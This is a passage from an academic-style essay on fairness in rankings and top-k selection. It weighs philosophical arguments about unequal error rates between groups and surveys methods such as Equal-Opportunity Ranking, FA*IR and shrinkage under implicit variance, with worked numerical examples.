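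Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, doubts whether fairness is owed to groups at all. He asks whether a procedure is unfair to individuals in virtue of their group, which is nearly the wording of premise two. One can accept this and still care about effects on communities. Long points out that the harm to a community may compound when a large share of its members are wrongfully detained. But that harm depends on the share of people affected, so it is also a reason to count errors per member.

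Small groups raise a different problem because their results vary so much by chance. If each person independently has a 10% chance of an error of 0.5, the expected error per person is 0.05 in both groups. The large group's average will almost always lie between 0.04 and 0.06. The group of ten will have no errors 35% of the time. It will have two or more errors 26% of the time, and its average will then be at least double the expected error.

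An unequal result therefore does not prove that anyone faced an unequal risk. Whether there is still reason to correct it depends on why equality matters. Parfit considers people who try to distribute something equally only to avoid favouritism. He says that they have no reason to correct the result if their procedure innocently fails, but that people who think equal shares are right in themselves do have a reason. Premise two is about risks before the evaluation, so it gives no reason to correct a gap that arose by luck.

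### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Much of the debate about error rates began with COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested, the tool had labelled 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both races, and a given score did correspond to about the same rearrest rate in each. Later proofs showed that when groups differ in how often the predicted event occurs, an imperfect tool generally cannot have both equal error rates across groups and scores that correspond to the same event rate in each group.

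Hedden argues that fairness does not require equal error rates. He imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to two rooms. Room A has twelve people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins. Room B has ten with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. The best possible rule predicts heads whenever the label is above 50%. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, the rule is wrong about 4 of the 20 people in room A and 8 of the 20 in room B. The rule takes no account of rooms, and it makes more errors in room B because more people there have coins that are hard to predict.

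The same can happen in a ranking. Suppose assessors never confuse applicants who are more than a point apart, and misorder closer pairs a third of the time. Room A's applicants have true scores of 9 and 1, and room B's have 5.5 and 5.0. Room A's expected error is zero. In room B, the better applicant has a one-in-three chance of an error of 0.5, so the average is about 0.08 per member. The averages differ because room B's scores are closer together, not because of which room anyone is in, so step three does not follow from premise two.

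Coins and people may differ in ways that matter. Hertweck's *People are not coins* (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden, written with three colleagues, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. Hedden accepts that race and gender, unlike rooms, affect people's traits and have been the basis of oppression. But he needs only one fair procedure with unequal errors to show that fairness does not require equal errors, and his example provides one.

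Long reaches a similar conclusion through a complaint from a student called Filbert. A class has two sections of 30 students. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the grader gives are correct. Section 1 gets ten Bs, two of them wrong, and section 2 gets twenty Bs, four of them wrong. Filbert, in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that 40% of the A papers in his section got a B, compared with only 10% in section 1.

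Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B there was just as likely to be wrong. He argues that nobody can complain that unequal rates are unfair if those rates give nobody a reason to prefer being in another group.

The example doesn't explain why A papers got Bs more often in section 2, and whether Long is right depends on the reason. If a paper's chance of a B depended only on the grade it deserved, A papers would get Bs about equally often in both sections. Section 2's A papers may have been closer to the borderline, in which case Filbert's risk came from his paper and Long is right. Or the grader may have expected weaker work from section 2 and marked borderline papers down. The same paper might then have earned an A in section 1, and Filbert has good reason to prefer that section. The Bs are 80% accurate in either case, so their accuracy can't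 be used to determine which explanation is correct.

Suppose the grader now gives a B to 10% of A papers and 80% of B papers in both sections, so that papers of the same quality are treated alike. Section 1 then has two A papers with Bs, and section 2 has one. When papers are ranked by grade, each of these falls below some B paper that got an A, so each has an item error of one grade. The error per member is 0.067 in section 1 and 0.033 in section 2, because section 1 has twice as many papers that the grader could mark too low. Treating papers of the same quality alike therefore does not produce equal errors per member when the groups differ in quality.

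Long's other main argument is weaker when applied to rankings. To equalise the rates in his example, the grader would have to raise some grades in section 2 or lower some in section 1, although nothing in the papers justifies doing so. An organiser who can buy more evaluations could instead add comparisons between the two applicants in room B, which would lower their error without adjusting anyone's score. This remedy isn't available for Hedden's coins, because the label already contains everything there is to know.

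Hellman gives error rates more weight, though not as a definition of fairness. She looks at the ratio between the two kinds of error, since it can reveal whose mistakes the designer took more seriously. One of her examples is an exam with these results:

| Per 100 students | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, got an A | 60 | 16 |
| Unprepared, got an A | 20 | 5 |
| Prepared, got a C | 6 | 22 |
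| Unprepared, got a C | 14 | 57 |

The exam gives the wrong grade to 26 women and 27 men, so it is about equally accurate for both. But its mistakes mostly raise women's grades and lower men's. The rate of undeserved As is about 6.5 times the rate of undeserved Cs among women, but only about a seventh of it among men. Item error reflects part of this difference because it counts only the people placed too low. It averages 0.06 of a grade step per woman and 0.22 per man.

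Hellman treats the imbalance as a reason to check whether the data are biased and whether the procedure carries an earlier injustice forward. She says it does not prove that the exam is unfair, because it could result from the difference in how many men and women were prepared. She also doubts that being judged by a less accurate test is, by itself, unfair between groups. The test might err in a group's favour, and a well-prepared student who cannot stand out has a complaint about the test whatever their sex.

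Hedden accepts that unequal rates can be evidence of unfairness, and Long says they can be a symptom of it. Both therefore disagree with Hellman mostly about how strong that evidence is. For the proportional target, this supports treating a gap in per-member error as a reason to investigate, but not forcing the gap to zero whatever its cause.

### Unequal errors within a group

The proportional target allows one member of a group of ten to bear all of the group's error. If nobody could have predicted which member it would be, all ten had the same expected error, so premise two is satisfied. One could still object, separately, that one large loss is worse than ten small ones.

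The case is different if it was predictable who would have the large error. Suppose that this person was the only one of the ten with a foreign degree, and that the assessors regularly misjudge such degrees. That applicant faced a much larger expected burden than the other nine because they belonged to a group that the employer did not record. Premise two applies to that group as much as to the recorded one. Applying the premise consistently leads to ever smaller groups, which, like the group of ten, provide too little data to separate risk from luck.

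Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, deal with part of this problem in mortgage lending. They order applicants by the size of the model's error and check whether a group is over-represented among the largest errors, as well as in the full sample. On US mortgage data, their tests rejected equal distributions of error for all four types of model they tried. They also describe earlier work on lending in which race seemed to have little influence overall but a strong one among applications for large loans, which an audit of the overall average would have missed.

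### Bias that moves a whole group down

Equal random error does not protect against assessors who mark a whole group down. If prejudice leads assessors to judge Anna, whose true score is 0.9, as if her score were 0.45, she beats Ben, whose score is 0.6, only 43% of the time instead of 60%. Extra comparisons do not correct this. An algorithm that estimates scores from these comparisons will put Anna at 0.45 and detect no error in the ranking, although her real item error is 0.3.

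Biased records can mislead in the same way. Hellman recalls a US Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state relied on arrest figures for drunk driving. Justice Brennan suspected that the police arrested reckless young men while women in the same condition were "chivalrously escorted home".

This objection applies more to the measurement than to the argument. Anna's expected burden is larger because of her group, so what happened to her is unfair under premise two. The employer cannot detect this from the estimated errors, which may be equal. A gap in measured error is a reason to look for unfairness, but finding no gap is little reassurance without independent evidence of quality.

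Premise two does not cover injustices that change the true scores. If one group went to worse schools, a ranking with no item error will still place many of its members lower. Hellman calls this compounding injustice when the ranking uses the effects of past unfairness to justify worse treatment now. Hedden advises using other remedies where possible. He compares the problem to congestion charges, which burden poorer drivers most. A city could make the charge more complicated, but cutting taxes for low earners would usually be better. He admits that an algorithm's designer often has no power over anything else, and that changing the algorithm may then be the best option.

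### Equal care or equal accuracy

Step four is sound, and premise one is a problem mainly for short lists. Premise two holds up well if applicants have equal claims to a careful evaluation and if the premise gives no reason to make anyone worse off for the sake of equality. It directly supports a condition on individuals, that two people of the same quality should have the same expected error, whatever their groups.

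If two groups have the same spread of true scores, this condition also gives them the same expected error per member, and the proportional target follows. If the spreads differ, the condition does not ensure equal expected error, and step three needs another premise about what the claim to a careful evaluation includes. This could be a claim to equal care, which the organiser satisfies by giving everyone the same number of equally good ratings. The applicants at 5.5 and 5.0 would then have no complaint about their higher risk of error. If it is instead a claim to equal accuracy, the organiser owes those two applicants more ratings than the ones at 9 and 1, because they are harder to tell apart. The proportional target needs something like the claim to equal accuracy, which is much more contestable than the principle that nobody should be worse off because of their group.

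## Group size or number of deserving candidates as the yardstick

The argument for the proportional target starts from the burden of being ranked too low. When only the top k get anything, a low rank is a burden only if it makes someone lose a place. Item error does not reflect this. If a firm hires the top two in the four-item example, C's error of 0.1 still counts, although C does not lose a job because of it. A top-k list therefore needs its own way of counting errors, and group size is no longer the obvious number to divide them by.

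### Wrongful exclusions and inclusions

An item is *deserving* if it would be in the top k of a ranking by true score. Leaving out a deserving item is a *wrongful exclusion*, and including an undeserving one is a *wrongful inclusion*. If no items tie at the cut-off, exactly k items are deserving.

The total numbers of wrongful exclusions and wrongful inclusions are always equal. If c of the k places go to deserving items, the other k − c places go to undeserving ones, and k − c deserving items are left out. For example, a firm that hires ten people and misses two of the ten best applicants also hires two who are not among the ten best.

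This equality need not hold within a single group. A group's number of places equals its number of deserving members, minus its wrongful exclusions, plus its wrongful inclusions. It gains places overall if more of its members are wrongly included than wrongly excluded, and some other group then loses places. A group can also break even, but this does not help the members who were wrongly excluded. For example, if ten members deserve a place, but four of them miss out and four undeserving members get in, the group still has ten places.

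Counting exclusions ignores how bad each one is, so missing the best applicant counts the same as missing the one who only just deserved a place. One could instead add up the true-score gaps between each excluded item and the worst item on the list, which gives 0.5 for A in the four-item example. Both methods require choosing between group size and number of deserving candidates as the yardstick, and counts keep the arithmetic simple.

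### A thousand applicants for 100 places

Suppose 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B compete for 100 places. Of the 100 applicants who deserve a place, 90 are in A and 10 are in B. Because the evaluations are noisy, the list wrongly excludes 20 deserving applicants. The table shows how two yardsticks would divide these exclusions between the groups.

| Errors in proportion to | Excluded A | Excluded B | Share of all A | Share of all B | Share of deserving A | Share of deserving B |
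|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 16 | 4 | 2% | 2% | 18% | 40% |
| Number deserving | 18 | 2 | 2.25% | 1% | 20% | 20% |

Under the group-size yardstick, a deserving B applicant is more than twice as likely to miss out as a deserving A applicant, because only 5% of B's members deserve a place, compared with 11.25% of A's. If the deserving applicants excluded from each group equal 2% of its members, dividing by these shares gives an exclusion rate among deserving applicants of 18% in A and 40% in B. The two yardsticks agree if and only if every group has the same share of deserving members, for example if 80 A applicants and 20 B applicants deserved a place.

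In a full ranking, every item except the worst can have an item error, so a group's size is nearly the number of its members at risk. In a top-k list, only deserving members can be wrongly excluded, so dividing by group size can give odd results. If an advertising campaign attracts 200 more B applicants with no chance of a place, B makes up a third of the pool, and its proportional share of the 20 exclusions rises from 4 to almost 7. Two-thirds of the deserving B applicants could then miss out without the ranking breaching the target. The target can also be impossible to meet. With 60 wrongful exclusions in the original pool, B's share would be 12, but only ten B applicants deserve a place.

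Neither row of the table determines who gets the places, because that also depends on the wrongful inclusions. Suppose deserving applicants miss out at the same rate in both groups, and undeserving applicants get in at the same rate in both. Then about 16 of the 20 wrongful inclusions go to A and 4 to B, and the final list has 88 A and 12 B applicants. B gains two places on balance because it has many more undeserving members than deserving ones.

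### The case for each yardstick

The number of deserving members is a better yardstick than group size for a top-k list. The best argument for group size is about applicants who do not yet know how good they are. Under the group-size yardstick, a randomly chosen member of either group has a 2% chance of deserving a place and missing it, which seems to satisfy the premise that nobody should face a larger expected burden because of their group. But a member of B has a low chance of deserving a place and a high chance of missing it if they do, so someone who deserves a place has good reason to prefer being in A. If deserving applicants in the two groups are equally good, the group-size yardstick violates the condition that people of the same quality should face the same expected error.

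A second argument for group size is that an employer knows how many members each group has, but not how many deserve a place, and past scores may be biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this problem *label bias* and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. Their main example is arrest records, which can reflect heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods as well as differences in crime. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) proves that an institution selects too few members of a group if it systematically underestimates their scores.

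Suppose that 80 A applicants and 20 B applicants truly deserve a place, but biased assessors marked B down, so the records show 90 and 10. With accurate records, both yardsticks would divide the exclusions 16 to 4. An employer who uses the recorded numbers of deserving applicants aims for 18 and 2, and calculates from the records that both groups have an exclusion rate of 20%. If all the wrongful inclusions go to A, B gets eight places, so at least 12 of its 20 truly deserving applicants (60%) miss out. In A, at most 23% of the truly deserving applicants miss out if the bias does not change the order within each group.

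Switching to group size does not solve this problem, because the employer would still use the same records to decide which exclusions are wrongful. The group-size yardstick would allow four exclusions among the ten B applicants recorded as deserving, so B could get only six places. Doubts about the records are a better reason to collect new evidence of quality than to change the yardstick. Without such evidence, one could assume that the same share of each group deserves a place. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-constrained Fairness*, mention this assumption as a justification for equal selection rates and trace it to the world-view "We're All Equal", which denies innate differences between groups. An employer who accepts it could set the deserving numbers at 80 and 20 regardless of the records.

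### Candidates close to the cut-off

A third possible yardstick is the number of a group's deserving members who are close to the cut-off. They are the most likely to be wrongly left out, because noise rarely excludes somebody far above the cut-off.

Suppose the assessors never miss anyone well above the cut-off, but miss 40% of the deserving applicants close to it in both groups. If 40 of the 90 deserving A applicants and all ten deserving B applicants are close, the assessors will on average exclude 16 deserving A applicants and 4 deserving B applicants. That is 18% of the deserving applicants in A and 40% in B, although the assessors are equally accurate for both groups. To equalise the rates at 20%, the employer would have to miss 45% of the close A applicants and only 20% of the close B applicants.

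Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of *infra-marginality*, a term from economics and statistics. A decision-maker who holds everyone to the same standard applies the same cut-off to both groups, and one can check this only by looking at people near the cut-off, or margin. An error rate also includes people far from the margin, so it depends on how scores are distributed within a group. If the distributions differ, the error rates will usually differ too, even if the estimates are equally good for both groups.

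Corbett-Davies and Goel's evidence comes from Broward County, Florida, where 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. They fitted a model to predict these rearrests. Given one defendant who was rearrested and one who was not, it scored the rearrested defendant higher 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% among white defendants. Despite this similar accuracy, a single cut-off at 25% risk wrongly flagged black defendants much more often. The best way to equalise these false alarms was to detain white defendants above a 17% risk and black defendants only above 31% (the 2018 text swaps the two figures, which contradicts its own discussion of them). Making the predictions for black defendants worse, until the model scored the rearrested defendant higher only 57% of the time, would also equalise the false alarms.

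Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that separate cut-offs can harm both groups, since one group has too many people in jail and the other may suffer more crime. This argument is weaker for top-k lists. A court can detain more or fewer people, but a list has exactly k places, so a lower cut-off for B gives B places that would have gone to A. Corbett-Davies and Goel also note that policymakers might decide to favour certain groups when resources are limited. Their statistical point still applies, so unequal exclusion rates do not prove that the evaluations were worse for one group.

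Dividing by the number of close candidates accounts for this, but the result depends on how wide a band of true scores counts as close. If the band includes all deserving applicants, this yardstick is the same as the second. If the band is narrow enough to include only applicants of the same quality, it tests directly whether equals face the same risk, but it may contain too few people to tell. The employer should also use the same band for both groups. If the band were wider for a group with noisier evaluations, poor evaluation would increase the number that the group's errors are divided by, which would hide part of the problem.

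### Equal-Opportunity Ranking

The most developed alternative to the proportional target uses the number of deserving candidates. In *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, Rastogi and Joachims (2024) consider human reviewers who work down a ranked list and stop at a point not known in advance. A candidate is qualified if the reviewers would accept them, and a model has given each candidate a probability of being qualified. "Qualified" differs slightly from "deserving" here, because the number of qualified candidates can be larger or smaller than k.

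In their main example, 12,000 people apply for 500 college places, and a model estimates each applicant's probability of being qualified. The model has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants and gives 1,000 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 9,000 a probability of 0.01. It has much less data on the 2,000 minority applicants and gives all of them 0.1. If the college reviews the applicants with the highest probabilities first, it fills its places before reaching any minority applicants, although about 200 of them are qualified. This can happen even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate on average in both groups.

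The proposed criterion is that every top-k list, for every k, should contain the same expected fraction of each group's qualified candidates:

Rₐ(k)/Rₐ = Rᵦ(k)/Rᵦ.

Here Rₐ is the expected number of qualified candidates in group A, and Rₐ(k) is the expected number among group A's candidates in the first k places. Both are sums of probabilities, so one can apply the criterion without knowing which individuals are qualified. Rastogi and Joachims justify the criterion by comparing it with a lottery. If the college reviewed applications in random order, it would on average find the same fraction of the qualified applicants in each group. Their method, *Equal-Opportunity Ranking*, keeps this property but finds qualified applicants much faster.

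The probabilities in the example determine how much faster. On average, the majority has 990 qualified applicants and the minority has 200, so 500 places are enough for 42% of the qualified applicants in each group. The table shows roughly how many applications the college would have to review to fill its places.

| Order of review | Applications reviewed | Qualified majority found | Qualified minority found |
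|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 560 | 51% | 0% |
| In proportion to group size | 650 | 49% | 5% |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1,300 | 42% | 42% |
| Random | 5,000 | 42% | 42% |

Reviewing in proportion to group size hardly helps the minority, because most of the minority applicants reviewed are not qualified. Equal-Opportunity Ranking helps, but the college has to review more than twice as many applications as it would if it started with the applicants most likely to be qualified. It reviews about 840 minority applicants with a 0.1 probability of being qualified, while leaving out about 540 majority applicants with a probability of 0.9. Qualified applicants in both groups have a 42% chance of review on average, but within the majority, those at 0.9 have a 46% chance and the 90 or so at 0.01 have none. Rastogi and Joachims acknowledge that their method does not improve fairness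 within groups.

#### How the method builds a list

The method first sorts each group by probability. For each place in the list, it compares the best remaining candidate from each group and picks the one that leaves the smaller gap between the groups' fractions.

A smaller example from the paper has 17 candidates in group A and 8 in group B, with four expected to be qualified in each. A's first two candidates each have a 0.9 probability of being qualified, and B's first two each have 0.6. Ranking an A candidate first would create a gap of 0.9/4, or 0.225, while ranking a B candidate first creates a gap of 0.6/4, or 0.15, so a B candidate goes first. An A candidate goes second, which reduces the gap to 0.075. B gets the third place and A the fourth.

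| Rule for the top four | Expected qualified from A | Expected qualified from B | Total | Gap between fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| Shares by group size | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.15 |

In this example, the more equal list has on average 0.3 fewer qualified candidates than the less equal one. Four candidates chosen at random would include only 1.28 qualified ones on average.

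Exact equality is rarely possible because candidates come in whole numbers, but Rastogi and Joachims prove a limit on the gap. For two groups, the gap is at most half the sum of p/R for the groups, where p is the highest probability in a group and R is its expected number of qualified candidates. This limit is (0.225 + 0.15)/2, or about 0.19, in the small example and less than a tenth of a percentage point for the 12,000 applicants. They also prove that the list contains nearly as many qualified candidates as any list with an equally small gap, and exactly as many when the gap is zero. The method works for more than two groups, with similar guarantees.

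#### Assumptions and experiments

These results depend on three assumptions. The probabilities must be *calibrated* within each group, so that about 10% of the candidates given a probability of 0.1 are qualified. Human review must reveal, without bias or error, whether a candidate is qualified. Each candidate must belong to only one group. If the model learned from decisions that underrated group B, and the reviewers share that prejudice, the method will equalise the wrong fractions.

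In simulations, Rastogi and Joachims added up the gap over every position in the list. When the model was much less certain about one group, the total was 1.07 for Equal-Opportunity Ranking, 11.09 for shares by group size and 15.41 for highest probability first. A random order scored 5.96, because a single lottery can easily favour one group by chance. Equal-Opportunity Ranking was worse than highest probability first at finding qualified candidates, scoring 10.44 against 12.11 for improvement over a random ranking. When the model was almost equally certain about both groups, these scores were nearly the same, at 14.58 and 14.62.

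The second test used US census records from 2018 and treated an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for being qualified. The model had to learn the probabilities from data, and the researchers measured the gaps using people's actual incomes. With Equal-Opportunity Ranking, the gap stayed close to zero for white and black people in Alabama and small for four racial groups in New York, while the other methods did worse. The third test compared Amazon's own brands with other brands in its search results. For at least some list lengths, the actual results were further from equal fractions than those of Equal-Opportunity Ranking, possibly in favour of Amazon's brands. The researchers do not treat this as proof of unfairness, because Amazon may use information that their model lacked, such as star ratings.

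The tests show that the method achieves equal fractions when the probabilities are good, but not whether equal fractions are worth the extra reviews. The case for them is strongest when, as in the college example, further review can provide information the model lacks. A qualified minority applicant then loses a real chance if the college never reads the application.

### Equal rates when places are scarce

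Equal exclusion rates are less open to the levelling-down objection because places are limited. If group B's rate is higher than group A's, moving a place from A to B lowers the highest rate. Goethals and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that, with a fixed number of places, minimising the worst-off group's harm also makes the groups' harms equal. The proof assumes that a group's harm falls whenever it gets more places. For wrongful exclusions, minimising the highest group rate therefore also equalises the rates among deserving candidates, apart from rounding. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, uses the same principle to equalise the fraction of deserving people selected from each group at a fixed selection rate.

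Equal rates can still greatly reduce the number of deserving people who get a place. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, show that when a model is less informative about one group, equal rates often give that group more places per member than the other. The resulting reduction has no upper limit. Suppose two equally large groups each have 1% deserving members, and the model identifies them perfectly in one group but cannot tell anyone apart in the other. Finding one deserving person takes one place in the first group and 100 in the second, so only two of 101 places go to deserving people. Without the fairness requirement, all 101 could. The ratio gets worse as deserving people become rarer.

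The paper's alternative, *achievable equal opportunity*, changes the divisor to the number of deserving members the organiser could have found by giving every place to that group. The paper also adapts *proportional fairness*, an older rule for dividing resources. The adapted rule weights the logarithm of each group's successes per member by group size and maximises the sum. With these weights, splitting a group at random does not change the result, as with the corrected weights in the ranking formula.

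The difference is clear if the college with 12,000 applicants can review only 500 of them.

| Rule | Majority reviewed | Minority reviewed | Qualified found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 500 | 0 | 450 |
| Proportional fairness | 417 | 83 | 383 |
| Achievable equal opportunity | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 177 | 323 | 192 |

With 500 reviews, the college could find at most 450 qualified applicants in the majority or 50 in the minority. Achievable equal opportunity finds half of each, 225 and 25. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that, with two groups, this rule always finds at least half as many deserving people as a ranking without a fairness requirement. But the less the college knows about a group, the fewer of its qualified members the rule requires it to find. Here the college finds only 12.5% of all qualified minority applicants, compared with 23%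 of qualified majority applicants. It could also raise its score by learning less about the minority, without finding any more qualified minority applicants.

*Yielding Fairness* (2026) instead defines when a candidate who misses out has a valid objection, then compares these objections across groups after weighting candidates by value. A group that loses its strongest candidates can therefore fare worse than one that loses the same number of borderline candidates.

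### Rules about how many are chosen

Much of the research on fair top-k lists concerns *representation*, the number of places each group gets. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) requires a minimum share of a protected group at every cutoff, from the top place alone to the whole list, and uses a statistical test to allow for chance. If the required share is 40% and the significance level is 10%, the first five places must include at least one protected candidate and the first nine at least two.

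A list can pass such a test even if all its errors fall on one group. The B-only ranking of the nine items passes because it has one B item in every three places. A correct list can also fail. If the required minimum proportion is 20%, B's share of the 1,000 applicants, the same test applied to the top 100 alone requires at least 15 B applicants, but the correct list has ten. To pass, the employer would have to include at least five undeserving B applicants and exclude at least five deserving A applicants.

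Later work has improved these tests and the algorithms for meeting them, but has mostly kept the same aim:

- Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA*IR*, adapt the test to pools that run out of candidates. The original test treats each place as an independent draw, which becomes inaccurate when the list takes more than about a tenth of the pool. They leave equal opportunity to future work because it would require information about true scores.
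- Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Aggregation*, give the first efficient algorithm that finds the best way to combine several rankings into one top-k list while keeping each group's number of places between a lower and an upper limit.
- Cai (2026), in *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, adjusts how the scores are calculated. In one illustration, a college that weights grades and test scores equally selects 150 women and 30 black applicants for 500 places, short of its minimums of 40% and 10%. Giving grades a weight of 60% meets both.
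- *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) includes a measure of how far the groups' shares at several list lengths differ from their shares of the pool.

None of these rules requires knowing who deserves a place, which is useful when the available scores are biased. Zehlike and colleagues give the example of black pilots who have fewer flying hours because they had fewer opportunities to fly. An employer with independent reason to think these pilots' scores are too low can use a minimum share to offset the disadvantage. But the places may not go to the pilots whom the scores underrated, so an employer who wants to know whether deserving pilots are still missing out has to count wrongful exclusions separately.

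## How errors become uneven between groups, and how to detect it

A group's total error is sometimes proportional to its size without any intervention. If every applicant gets m ratings, each with normal noise of standard deviation σ, then an applicant's average rating differs from their true score by about 0.8σ/√m on average, whatever their group. With σ = 1 and four ratings each, that is about 0.4 points per person, or 320 points in a group of 800 and 80 in a group of 200.

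These errors in estimated scores lead to equal errors in the ranking if the groups also have the same distribution of true scores, since closely matched applicants swap places more often than applicants who are far apart. The examples below mostly keep the distributions the same, so that any gap between groups comes from the evaluations.

### Noisier evaluations of one group

A recruiter may find it easier to judge applicants from local schools than from foreign ones. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, study selection when estimates are right on average for both groups but noisier for one. They call the difference in noise *implicit variance* because decision-makers are often unaware of it.

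Suppose true scores in both groups are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise in the estimates has a variance of 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B, and an employer accepts everyone whose estimate is above 2. In each group, 2.3% of applicants have a true score above 2. With the noise added, the estimates have a variance of 1.25 in A and 2 in B, so 3.7% of A and 7.9% of B pass. B has the higher pass rate because its larger noise raises the estimates of more applicants with middling true scores above 2.

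An employer who knows about the noise would trust a high estimate less if it came from group B. With these distributions, the best guess at an applicant's true score is the estimate divided by (1 + noise variance). This *shrinks* the estimate towards the mean, multiplying it by 0.8 in A and by 0.5 in B. An estimate of 2.6 becomes 2.08 for an A applicant and 1.3 for a B applicant. After shrinking, 1.3% of A and 0.2% of B pass the cut-off of 2, so the noise now puts B at a disadvantage, although it helped B when the raw estimates were used.

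Emelianov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. If fewer than half of the candidates get a place, ranking by raw estimates selects a larger share of the noisier group, and ranking by shrunk estimates selects a smaller share. If more than half get a place, both results reverse.

A top-k list has a fixed number of places, so the cut-off adjusts to fill them. Suppose each group has 20,000 applicants and there are 910 places, one for every applicant whose true score is above 2. The table compares the two rules with a third that gives both groups the same selection rate.

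| Ranking rule | Places for A | Places for B | Deserving A excluded | Deserving B excluded | Average true score on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimates | 216 | 694 | 64% | 58% | 1.75 |
| Equal selection rates | 455 | 455 | 42% | 67% | 1.90 |
| Shrunk estimates | 694 | 216 | 29% | 80% | 1.95 |

The raw estimates give B more than three times as many places as A, yet they come closest to equal exclusion rates. B needs the extra places because only 28% of B's places go to deserving applicants, compared with 75% of A's. Shrinking the estimates produces the best list and reduces the overall exclusion rate from 61% to 54%, but it excludes four out of five deserving B applicants. The college that gave all its minority applicants a probability of 0.1 had the same problem, which Equal-Opportunity Ranking is meant to correct.

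A *group-blind* algorithm, which is not given each applicant's group, cannot shrink the two groups' estimates by different amounts unless other information reveals the group.

In this model, equal selection rates always produce a better list than selecting by raw estimates, except when exactly half of the candidates get a place, because the two rules then coincide. Emelianov and colleagues tested this on the marks of 384,977 candidates in India's 2009 joint entrance exam. They treated the marks as true scores and added artificial noise, in some versions much more for women than for men. When few candidates were selected and the women's noise was large, equal rates raised the average mark of those selected by up to about 30%. When the noise was similar for women and men, equal rates lowered it by about 2%, because more men had very high marks. Because the noise was artificial, the test does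 not show how often real evaluations differ this much.

Candidates may also respond to the noise. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) models candidates who choose how much effort to make and an employer who ranks them by shrunk estimates. If the reward is large and effort is equally hard for everyone, candidates in the group with noisier evaluations work harder on average, and the other group ends up underrepresented. If effort is harder for one group, for example because its members cannot afford preparatory courses, that group is underrepresented whichever group has the noisier evaluations. With small rewards and few places, the group with noisier evaluations is underrepresented. An employer who sees few B applicants on a list therefore cannot conclude that noise is the cause.

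### Less training data

Many employers now score applicants with a model trained on past cases. If fewer of those cases come from one group, the model's scores for that group may be less accurate. A simple assumption is that the average error for a group is proportional to one over the square root of its number of cases, as it is for an average of independent ratings.

Suppose there are 800 A applicants and 200 B applicants, and the training data contain the same numbers. The error per member is then twice as large in B, because √800 is twice √200. A has four times as many members, so its total error is twice B's. This square-root pattern gives a ratio of 2 to 1, which falls between the proportional target of 4 to 1 and the equal-total target of 1 to 1.

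This pattern is most plausible if each group has its own model. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, use a more general formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

average error in group h = a/nₕ^p + b/n^q + c.

Here nₕ is the number of training examples from group h, and n is the total across all groups. The constants a, b and c can differ between groups, and c is error that no amount of data removes. The square-root pattern occurs when p is 1/2 and both b and c are zero. If a shared model learns something useful from all groups, b is above zero and the gap narrows. With a = b = 1, p = q = 1/2 and c = 0, B's error per member is 1.5 times A's, and A's total error is 2.6 times B's. Setting c to 0.1 in both groups raises the ratio of total errors to 3.3 to 1, which is fairly close to proportional.

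In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a group's share of the training data on accuracy varies widely. They took trained image and text classifiers and trained them further on eleven mixtures of two groups, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of examples the same. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the further training included any, but a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the further training left them out. The slope of accuracy against a group's share ranged from 0 to 0.14. Alloula and colleagues also tried fitting power laws like Rolf and colleagues', but used straight lines instead because the power-law fits changed so much with small changes in the data.

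How differently the model represented the two groups internally was a better predictor of which groups benefited most from extra examples. Those groups were not consistently the ones that had been rare in the original data or the ones on which the model had performed worst. If the model represented the two groups similarly, it learned about one from examples of the other. In a compatible theoretical result for shared models, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds that data from either group can help both, but the same estimation error can harm one group more if its members have different characteristics.

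A group can also have many training examples but few high-scoring ones, which are the relevant ones for a top-k list. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studies automated scoring of school pupils who are learning English. High-scoring English learners are especially rare in the training data, so the model learns to recognize high-scoring work almost entirely from other pupils. A selection model could have the same problem with any group that had few successful applicants in the past, even if many applied.

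The square-root pattern is a reasonable first guess for separate models but often too pessimistic for a shared one. None of these experiments measured errors in a ranking, so an employer has to measure the gap to know how large it is.

### Comparing the leaders more often

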